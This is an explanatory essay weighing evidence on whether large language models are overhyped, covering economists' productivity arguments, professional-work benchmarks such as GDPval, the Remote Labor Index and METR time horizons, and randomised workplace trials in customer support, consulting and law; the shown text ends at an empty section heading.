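# Are large language models overhyped? The evidence on how useful they are and how widely

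## What "overhyped" could mean, and who says what

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce text, computer code and other output on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought such models to the general public in late 2022, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini compete with it. Their makers present them as the start of an economic transformation, and investors have acted accordingly. Matthew Scherer's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* puts the largest technology companies' expected spending on AI infrastructure at $650 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. Critics say the models are overhyped. The dispute has lasted as long as the products have, partly because people mean different things by "overhyped".

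Training starts with a program that contains no information about words. The program predicts the next word of a passage, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the right word slightly more likely next time. This happens trillions of times. Nobody gives the program a dictionary, as a book extract in Fortune (2026) explains, yet by the end it has a workable way to represent what words mean. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method, said in 2018 that such a system has a great deal of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people." Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

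The sceptic Scherer argues from the same facts that a machine built to predict plausible text will always produce some falsehoods, whatever the later improvements. But the fact that a program learned by predicting words does not settle whether it can solve a given problem, which has to be tested directly.

Most people know language models as chatbots, which answer a question and stop. An agent is a language model with tools and permission to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. To fix a fault in a program, for example, an agent reads the files, edits one, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2026), wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", meaning December 2025. Martin Fowler, in *November Inflection*, dates the change to a month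 earlier, when Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model, and quotes a programmer of almost four decades who has since stopped writing code by hand. These are the impressions of people who like the tools, and programmers have misjudged their own speed before. In a 2025 study that Scherer cites, they were 19 per cent less productive with AI but believed they were more productive by about the same margin. Even so, a trial or essay from before the end of 2025 concerns a weaker product than today's.

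### Four claims behind one word

Calling something overhyped compares a claim with an outcome, so the charge is incomplete unless it specifies who made the claim and when it was supposed to come true. In *The AI Illusion*, Roberto Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and many of his colleagues in speech recognition thought natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they went on thinking so for decades. Bill Gates at various times expected speech recognition to become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Meeting the expectations of that period took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology. A critic who called speech recognition overhyped in 2000 was right that the predicted dates were too early, but would have been wrong to conclude that machines would never manage it.

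With language models, the word may deny any of four claims:

- *Capability*: what the models can do, such as finding a bug or drafting a sound contract.
- *Breadth*: how many kinds of work they help. A model may be excellent at code and of little use to a roofer.
- *Value*: how much output or welfare they add. A quick draft of a document that nobody needed adds none.
- *Timing*: how soon the benefits arrive, and whether they arrive soon enough to repay the investment.

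One can accept some of these and reject others, as does Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of the technology. When a reader urged him to stop repeating the "myth" that language models help programmers, he replied that it would be "intellectually dishonest to say there is no value for coders", and he named Anthropic's coding agent as a reason. He also thinks the investment is irrational. These views are consistent because a tool can be worth its price to a programmer even if the companies that sell it are worth far less than their shareholders paid.

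Timing is the claim people most often confuse with the others. Scherer separates it from value, arguing that lenders have financed many data centres with loans due within a few years, so a crash could follow even if AI transforms the economy later. He doubts that AI will do so, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

### The economists' terms

Much of the argument about value concerns productivity, which has two common measures. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. An insurance office that settles 2,000 claims in 400 hours of work has a labour productivity of 5 claims an hour. If it settles the same number in 320 hours, its labour productivity rises by 25 per cent, to 6.25 claims an hour.

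*Total factor productivity* is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains, and economists use it as a rough measure of efficiency. They calculate its growth by subtraction:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours)

Suppose that capital earns a third of national income and labour two thirds, and that in one year output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and hours by 1 per cent. Capital then contributes 1 percentage point of the growth in output and labour 0.67, which leaves about 1.3 per cent growth in total factor productivity. Labour productivity grows by about 2 per cent, and the difference arises because each worker has more equipment. A boom in data centres can therefore raise labour productivity through spending alone, before anyone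 works more efficiently.

A *general-purpose technology* spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI already shows all three traits. They find that its effect on national productivity has been small so far, but think that large and lasting effects are likely.

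The same paper shows why we need to distinguish *adoption*, whether a person or firm uses the models at all, from *intensity*, how much they use them. Carollo and colleagues report that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, though most firms use AI lightly or not at all. A firm where one employee consults a chatbot once a month may count as an adopter, just like a firm that runs agents all day. Optimists who cite the spread of the tools and sceptics who cite their light use can therefore both be quoting the evidence correctly.

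### Who says what

Marcus has been warning since August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. He argued again in November 2026 that companies training similar models on similar data can't keep a lead, so they compete on price while training and running the models remain expensive, which keeps profits out of reach. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, accepts that the models may improve, but says they may not do so "fast enough to justify the trillions being invested." This claim is about timing, and he admits that the high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. Three days later Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man?*, pointed to steep falls in technology shares and concluded that the bubble seemed to have popped. Share prices are evidence of what investors expect and what lenders will finance, but poor evidence of whether a model does useful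 work.

Marcus's complaint about the models' capability is that they are unreliable. He told another reader that they have uses, such as coding and brainstorming, but that you can never trust them the way you trust a calculator or a ruler. Lately he has put more emphasis on danger. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, published in September 2026, Marcus (2026) called for a public boycott because the leading companies were, by their own admission, doing something dangerous and irreversible without public consent. Someone could join that boycott and still think the models are very capable.

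Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, mainly disputes claims about how widely AI will be used and how much value it will add. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, that firms will profitably automate only about 5 per cent of tasks in the near term, and he still expects AI to raise total factor productivity by only about 0.55 per cent in all over a decade. He argues that automation pays only where a machine does a task significantly better or more cheaply than a person, after the cost of fitting it into the business. He would expect more from AI that let workers do things they could not do before. In remarks that the MIT Stone Center reproduced, he called selling agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition".

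In an exchange collected in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Acemoglu wrote that current models have "impressive capabilities" and that AI is potentially transformative. But he worries that the laboratories are producing "distorted intelligence", brittle systems that malfunction more as people ask more of them, and he would restrict them to safe domains. Joshua Gans, also an economist, replied that such restrictions would have prevented the experiments through which people discovered what AI is good for. If Gans is right, a forecast of narrow use could come true partly because policy restricted use.

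*Russell's Teapot*, a 2026 article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a research foundation, gives a harsher verdict. It examines eight predictions and rejects or scales back each. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's point that whoever makes an untestable claim carries the burden of proof. The article's case on capability is its weakest part. It argues that language models match patterns, cannot reason about causes and have reached a dead end. The last point is hard to reconcile with the findings of Carollo and colleagues, who report in the same year that models are improving steadily on the available benchmarks, by some measures at a growing pace. They also cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, as an example of AI speeding up research.

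INET makes a stronger case on how widely AI is used and whether the investment will pay off. Using Anthropic's usage data, the article reports that the tasks of around 40 per cent of American occupations hardly appear in what people ask the company's models to do, and that another 29 per cent have low to moderate exposure. These figures show where people use AI now, which may differ from where they could. The article also compares $2.9 trillion of extra American output by 2035 with $4.5 trillion of investment, and concludes that the return will most likely be negative. However, the comparison stops in 2035 and the output figure is based on a 2025 estimate, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether newer agents have made that estimate too low.

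Olivier Jutel's *Why large language models are an economic dead end* (2026) goes further still in its title. The summary of the article, which the New Zealand site Newsroom published in July 2026, rests on two observations, that developers who use AI are 19 per cent slower and that corporate AI budgets run out within hours. Scherer also cites the 19 per cent figure, which dates from the year before coding agents improved. High spending shows that a tool is expensive to run, but whether it is a dead end depends on what the firm got for the money.

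Other writers accept that the models are useful but reject the promises made about them. Molly White tried the tools for months before writing *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* in 2024. She found them good at proofreading, short pieces of code and repetitive chores, much like "an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern", and thought that critics who call them useless lose readers who know better. But she also thought that a "kind of useful" tool could not support a hundred-billion-dollar industry or justify its electricity use, badly paid data work and lost jobs. Her judgement that the tools could not design a whole software project is now dated, given what programmers hand to agents. She also asked whether anyone needs an email that one person uses AI to write and the recipient uses AI to read, and that question still stands.

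The technology analyst Benedict Evans calls AI "only" the biggest thing since the iPhone in Farnam Street's *Why AI Isn’t What You Think*. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) hold a related view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, and warn that by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, is the most prominent optimist about AI's value. He has long argued that AI is a general-purpose technology whose benefits would take time to show, and that measured productivity might dip while firms reorganised. He backed this with a bet that American productivity growth would average 1.8 per cent in the 2020s, according to the newsletter geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. In February 2026 he said the benefits were starting to appear. The government had cut its count of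 recent job growth by about 403,000 while output kept growing, according to his *Financial Times* article, which Carrigan (2026) quotes at length in *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying*. From this he calculated that productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, and he concluded that the economy was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase" (Fortune, 2026). In August he saw "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", though he expected effects on entry-level jobs, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026).

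Brynjolfsson's 2.7 per cent and Acemoglu's 0.55 per cent refer to different things. Brynjolfsson's figure is the growth of labour productivity in a single year, from all causes, while Acemoglu's is AI's contribution to total factor productivity over ten years. They do disagree about how much AI will add, but comparing the two numbers can't settle that.

Benjamin Todd's optimism is about the speed of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened and found that most, including his own, were too cautious. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd and Marcus could both be right, since models can improve faster than forecasters expected while the firms that build them lose money.

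### What each kind of evidence measures

Evidence on these claims comes from four levels, and a large gain at one can be nearly invisible at the next. In the insurance office, to use invented numbers, suppose that writing letters fills a fifth of a claims handler's week and that a language model halves the time a letter takes. An experiment on the *task* would measure a saving of 50 per cent. For the *worker*, that is 10 per cent of the week. If three handlers in ten use the model, the *firm* saves 3 per cent of its handlers' hours. If such offices account for a tenth of all hours worked, and nobody else saves any time, the *economy* saves 0.3 per cent of its hours.

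Experiments on tasks best show cause, because researchers can decide at random who gets the model, but they cannot show how often the task comes up in a real job. Usage records and surveys come closer to the worker's week, but records show what people asked for rather than what they gained, and surveys depend on people's guesses about their own time. Company accounts and payrolls show whether saved hours led to more output, lower costs or fewer staff. Often they did not, because of a *bottleneck*, a step that AI does not speed up. For example, if one busy manager must approve every letter, faster drafting only lengthens the queue. National statistics cover every firm, but they also reflect everything else that happened that year. American productivity growth has risen lately, but Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the rise to causes older than generative AI.

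## Tests on professional work

Researchers can test how many kinds of work language models can help with by giving a model a job that a client once paid a person to do, then comparing its work with the person's. Before anyone tried this on a large scale, researchers estimated the answer from job descriptions.

### Task exposure

The best-known estimate comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI. They started from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in each American occupation. Human annotators and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged whether access to a language model would cut the time a worker needs for each activity by at least half without lowering the quality. The team combined these ratings into an exposure score for each occupation. In simplified form, if a job has ten equally important tasks and the judges expect the model to halve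 the time for four of them, its exposure is 40 per cent.

The judges rated what was technically possible without watching people work, so a score of 40 per cent does not mean that models do 40 per cent of the job, or that anyone in the job uses one. A clerk whose employer bans chatbots has the same score as a clerk whose employer pays for them. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the ratings describe the models of early 2023, though much of the debate about the future of work still relies on them. The scores may therefore exaggerate how much people use the models today and understate what the models can now do. Economists have built estimates for the whole economy on ratings of this kind.

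### Single deliverables

*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, tests models on finished work instead of relying on judges' guesses. It covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. These 44 occupations, which include editors, estate agents, compliance officers and social workers, together earn $3 trillion a year. Experienced professionals wrote the 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has released 220, according to Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025). The model receives a request, usually with reference material, and returns a piece of work. Experts compare it with a professional's version, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

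OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 per cent in December 2025, and the best model scored roughly 74 per cent in updated results, so experts usually like the model's work on these tasks at least as much as the professional's. But these preferences don't measure how bad the losing version was. A report that loses because of its clumsy layout counts the same as one that loses because it gives the wrong tax advice, though an employer would care a great deal about the difference.

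The tasks are also small. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that experts need a median of 2.34 hours per task, and the median task comes with one reference file. It also introduces 83 new tasks, which the data company Snorkel AI created, with medians of 4 hours and six files. They cover 36 additional occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers.

### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested models on complete freelance jobs. Most of the researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, or Scale AI, a data company. The index has 240 projects from 23 fields. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reports on its *Remote Labor Index* page that they total more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 per project. One client wanted a 60-second animated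 advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a voiceover. Another wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold.

The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver everything the client asked for. Three evaluators compare its work with the paid professional's, and the majority decides. Scale Labs reports 94.4 per cent agreement between evaluators. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

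The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives the newest scores as 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent (38 of 240 projects) for Anthropic's Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the update to July 2026 and gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. The best score has risen sixfold in less than a year. Part of the rise may come from better tools, since the testers gave the newer models more than 30 professional programs and added a second agent to criticise the first one's drafts. The Center also shows three samples of Fable 5's work and judges that a client would accept none of them as finished.

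GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 per cent of its GDPval comparisons but passed 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects. The length of the projects doesn't seem to explain the low pass rate. When the Center grouped them by how long they had taken the professionals, the models' success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the projects got longer. If small errors were adding up, the rate should have fallen, since a model that gets each part of a project right nine times in ten gets all of a ten-part project right only 35 per cent of the time.

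The kind of work seems to matter more. Many GDPval tasks end in a document or a spreadsheet, which a model can write directly. Freelance projects often require the agent to operate design, video or audio software, which the Center considers the agents' weakest skill. Models still can't do some things that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game in real time. But they finish some coding and digital art tasks in minutes, when a person would need hours.

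The automation rate also gives no credit for partial success. An advertisement that a designer could fix in an hour counts the same as an empty folder. The 15.8 per cent therefore measures how often the model could replace the freelancer, and is a poor measure of how much time a freelancer could save by using it. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect models with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession.

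### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded.
2. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.
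3. The agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
5. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half.

The curve in the fourth step is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, and one can write it as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the 50 per cent horizon and b a number that sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is two hours and b is 1. The model then has one chance in three on a four-hour task, and its 80 per cent horizon is only half an hour.

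The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model may do much better or worse on any one of them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

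METR's task set at the start of 2026 was too easy for the newest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those. METR warned that its estimates of the task length a model could handle were unreliable above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the test with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the update found GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

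The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so the early doublings represented less progress than the later ones.

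The more important limit is the choice of tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The method also assumes that work which takes people longer is harder for AI, and the Center for AI Safety's freelance projects do not fit that assumption. Even within software, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it. METR's human testers also started each task without knowing the project, as a new employee would, and an experienced colleague who knew it would often be faster.

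*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published for real work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizons implied by benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from a general index of test scores, which may account for some of the gap. The gap is still wide enough to justify experiments with working programmers on their own projects.

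### Which jobs the tests cover

Most tests of agents concern programming. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 sets of tests, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET. A language model labelled a sample of the tasks by field of work and by skill, and a hand check of 90 labels found about 90 per cent agreement.

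Computing and mathematical jobs account for 7.6 per cent of American employment but dominate the tests. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88 per cent of management work and 70 per cent of legal work is digital, yet management makes up 1.4 per cent of the test examples and legal work 0.3 per cent. The tests also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, and largely neglect dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job. Wang and colleagues attribute these gaps to researchers' preference for tasks that are easy to state and check, though they note that an agent that writes good software can also help in other fields.

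GDPval covers more fields and skills than any other test in the study, though the researchers had only its 220 public tasks. But *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), a wider count, found that public tests touch only 24 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities. The other 17 are physical or managerial. Even the figure of 24 overstates the coverage, because the tests listed under "Assisting and Caring for Others" include several versions of a general-knowledge exam, and those under "Developing Objectives and Strategies" are a version of GDPval and the American bar exam.

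Without tests of this work, there is little direct evidence that AI is ready to run a department or that it is useless to a manager.

### Famous problems and ordinary office work

The strongest evidence of capability comes from research. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and scores 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. These results make it hard to maintain that language models only repeat what is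 in their training data.

The same model scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can carry out tasks in ordinary computer programs, and takes about 40 minutes per task. The two percentages aren't on a common scale, but the contrast fits how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this method. Results differ even between those two fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra holds the record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on software.

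A famous mathematical problem also comes with everything a solver needs, because the statement is complete and public and anyone competent can check the proof. Closing a small firm's monthly accounts is much easier for a person, but the bookkeeper has to know that one supplier always bills late, needs access to the bank account, and must answer to the owner and the tax office for mistakes. An employer can give a model the records and the access, though this takes effort, but cannot make it accountable, so a person still has to sign off on the accounts.

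Missing context is only part of the explanation. For its November update, METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that the models are weaker at judgement even when the assignment is clear, though they cover only two kinds of task, which METR chose for their relevance to AI research.

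### Cost, integration, checking and demand

These scores don't account for price. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per freelance project. If every attempt used the full amount, each success would cost about $950, well above the average project value of $580. A client could get much better value by giving the model only the kinds of project it usually completes. Costs also differ between models with similar scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 steps per GDPval task at its highest setting, compared with 60 for Fable 5.1.

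Checking a model's work also takes time. Suppose a professional needs T hours for a job, checking the model's attempt takes c hours, and the attempt is good enough with probability p. Using the model first takes c + (1 − p)T hours on average, so it saves time only if c is less than pT. For a typical GDPval task and a 70 per cent success rate, checking must take less than about 1.6 hours. For a 25-hour freelance project and Fable 5's success rate, the limit is about 4 hours. A model with a low success rate can therefore still save time if people can spot its failures quickly.

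That is not always easy. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Only someone who opened the 3D file would notice. The Center also tried an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 per cent.

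The testers also prepared the input files and software in advance, which is often a large part of the job in a company. All the projects are past client orders. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that clients are already changing what they ask for, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. If cheaper work leads clients to order more of it, a model could pass most of the old projects while freelancers stayed busy with new ones.

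## Controlled experiments outside software

The tests described so far compare a model with a professional, but employers usually want to know whether staff do better or faster work with a model than without one. To find out, researchers need two groups of people who are alike in every way that matters, except that only one group has the model.

### How an experiment isolates the effect

A *randomised trial* assigns a tool to people by chance and estimates its effect from the average difference in results between those who got it and those who didn't. Simply comparing users with non-users doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because the people who take up a new tool first are often more motivated or skilled than their colleagues. With random assignment, the groups differ in skill and motivation only by luck, which matters less as the groups grow.

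People who receive a tool may not use it. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 new customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, about half of whom received a language model's suggestions. The average agent with access used a suggestion in only 29 per cent of a day's chats. Access cut the time agents took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9 per cent. Dividing that by the share of chats in which agents used the tool implies that using it cut the time by about 28 per cent, assuming it makes no difference in chats where the agent ignores it.

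Firms that will not randomise may still introduce a tool to some staff before others. Such a *staggered rollout* lets researchers compare changes instead of levels. Suppose Ana solves 2.0 problems an hour in October and 2.5 in December, having received the tool in November, while Ben, who doesn't have it, goes from 1.8 to 2.0. Ana improved by 0.5 and Ben by 0.2, so the estimated effect is 0.3. With thousands of workers, researchers fit the equation

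y(i,t) = a(i) + d(t) + b × AI(i,t) + c × X(i,t) + error

where y is what worker i achieves in month t, a is that worker's usual level, d is whatever affects everyone that month, AI is 1 once the worker has the tool and 0 before, and X is the worker's experience. The effect is b. The method relies on Ana and Ben improving at the same rate without the tool, which would be false if managers gave it first to people who were already improving fast.

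### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used a rollout of this kind in *Generative AI at Work* (2023). They followed 5,172 support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered small American firms' questions about business software. The tool ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, and suggested replies that agents could send, change or ignore. Most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people gave the three-hour training session, so members of the same team started at different times.

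When the researchers adjusted only for date and location, they found that agents with the tool solved 24 per cent more problems an hour. The gain fell to 15 per cent when they also adjusted for each agent's usual productivity and experience, so more than a third of the apparent gain came from who got the tool and when. Because managers had chosen the order in which agents got the tool, the researchers also estimated the gain using the date each agent's team first received it, and the estimate was no smaller.

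Agents using the tool finished chats about 8.5 per cent faster and handled more of them at once. The share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed. The least skilled fifth solved 36 per cent more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and did slightly worse on both quality measures. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The supplier had given extra weight to the best agents' chats when training the model, so the tool probably passed on their habits to beginners.

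Alibaba's trial, which ran for four weeks in early 2024 with the company's own Qwen models, produced a smaller gain. Access to the tool shortened chats by 1.1 per cent and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often as before. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules determine what an agent may offer, and the tool did not change them. A customer who is refused a refund under those rules still doesn't get one, even if the agent explains the refusal more quickly and kindly.

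Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the weakest fifth of Alibaba's agents and fell by 0.28 for the strongest, who spent longer away in other chats when they used the tool. The direction matches the earlier study, but the size of the gain for the weakest is somewhat suspect, because agents who have had an unusually bad month tend to do better the next month even without help. The weakest agents with access to the tool improved from 2.18 to 2.98, almost exactly the estimated effect, which would mean that equally weak agents without it did not improve at all.

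### Writing, consulting and business problems

Noy and Zhang ran one of the first trials with ChatGPT in 2023. They gave about 450 graduates in professional jobs writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, a review that Rinehart (2026) presented to a US Senate committee, reports that people with ChatGPT took about 40 per cent less time and produced work of 18 per cent higher quality. The graders did not know who had used ChatGPT.

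Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and gave some of them GPT-4. On 18 realistic business tasks that suited the model, consultants who had it completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and earned quality ratings about 40 per cent higher. The researchers also set a managerial problem that they expected to be beyond the model, and consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly, apparently because they trusted a confident mistake, according to the newsletter aleximas in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of the model's abilities "jagged" because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides of it. Newer models have moved the boundary, so the particular problem matters less than the consultants' failure to notice that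 it was beyond the model.

Aleximas also describes two trials of teamwork. In a study of 776 Procter & Gamble employees working on product development, AI improved the solutions of both individuals and teams and narrowed the gap between technical and commercial staff. Ju and Aral had 2,310 people produce advertisements with either a human or an AI partner. People with AI partners produced about 73 per cent more advertising text per worker, but pairs of humans made better images.

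The trials above mostly compare people who already do similar jobs, so they provide little evidence about differences in education. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran an online experiment with 1,174 Argentine adults between September and November 2025. Participants had to read several sources, diagnose a business problem and answer an e-mail from an imaginary boss, with or without an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Without the assistant, the better-educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). The assistant raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 standard deviations and the better-educated group's by 0.834, reducing the gap to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size.

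Participants then answered questions about the same problem without the assistant. Those who had used it did no worse than the others, and the less educated kept a small gain, but a gap of 0.200 reopened. People who had relied heavily on the assistant and put in little effort did well on the e-mail but much worse afterwards. The session lasted about 21 minutes, so it cannot show how a year of relying on such a tool affects someone's skills. A high-school trial that Rinehart reviews gives some reason for concern. Nearly 1,000 pupils practised mathematics, some with GPT-4, and those who had used it scored 17 per cent worse than the others once it was taken away. Pupils who used a version designed to tutor them largely avoided this loss.

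### Law and the courts

The effect of newer models is easiest to see in law, because overlapping teams of researchers have run similar trials with successive models. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 helped students with multiple-choice exam questions but not with complex essays. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), a randomised trial with more realistic work, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

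In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) then tested two newer tools. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early "reasoning model", which works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI bases its answers on legal sources it looks up. Both improved the quality of students' work and raised their productivity by 50 to 130 per cent on five of six tasks. They did especially well on complex tasks such as drafting persuasive letters. Two years earlier, a sceptic could have cited GPT-4's poor results on essays as a limit of the technology.

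About 100 students took part in the next trial, which Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes. One group used a model to summarise a legal rule from several sources, and their memos were 50 to 70 per cent better than those of students without it. Everyone then applied the rule to a client's case without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better. Finally, everyone revised their analysis with AI. Weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. The students had only 20 minutes for this last step, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*

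The county court in Los Angeles receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments against debtors, most of whom never responded to the claim, and its staff spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) checked 188 cases that the court had approved and found that it should have rejected 4 per cent outright. They then had 66 law students review such cases, half of them with a GPT-4.1 assistant that gave a recommendation on each legal requirement and quoted the passage it relied on. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26 per cent faster.

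The gains depended on how the evidence was laid out. Errors about the size of the debt, which a reviewer has to trace through many pages, fell by 62 per cent. Accuracy barely changed on a requirement that involved comparing figures in two known places. Worledge and colleagues suggest that such tools help most where people can check an answer faster than they can find it, the same condition that the calculation of checking time gave for whole projects. They cite an earlier trial of 206 law students that fits this explanation. Highlighting the important passages of a complaint cut reading time by 30 per cent. Readers who don't trust a summary still have to read the document, and AI summaries alone neither saved time nor improved the work.

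Rinehart also reports a trial at Slovakia's central bank, which randomly gave some staff access to generative AI. The AI helped most with non-routine work, where people have to judge and combine information.

### Sales and small businesses

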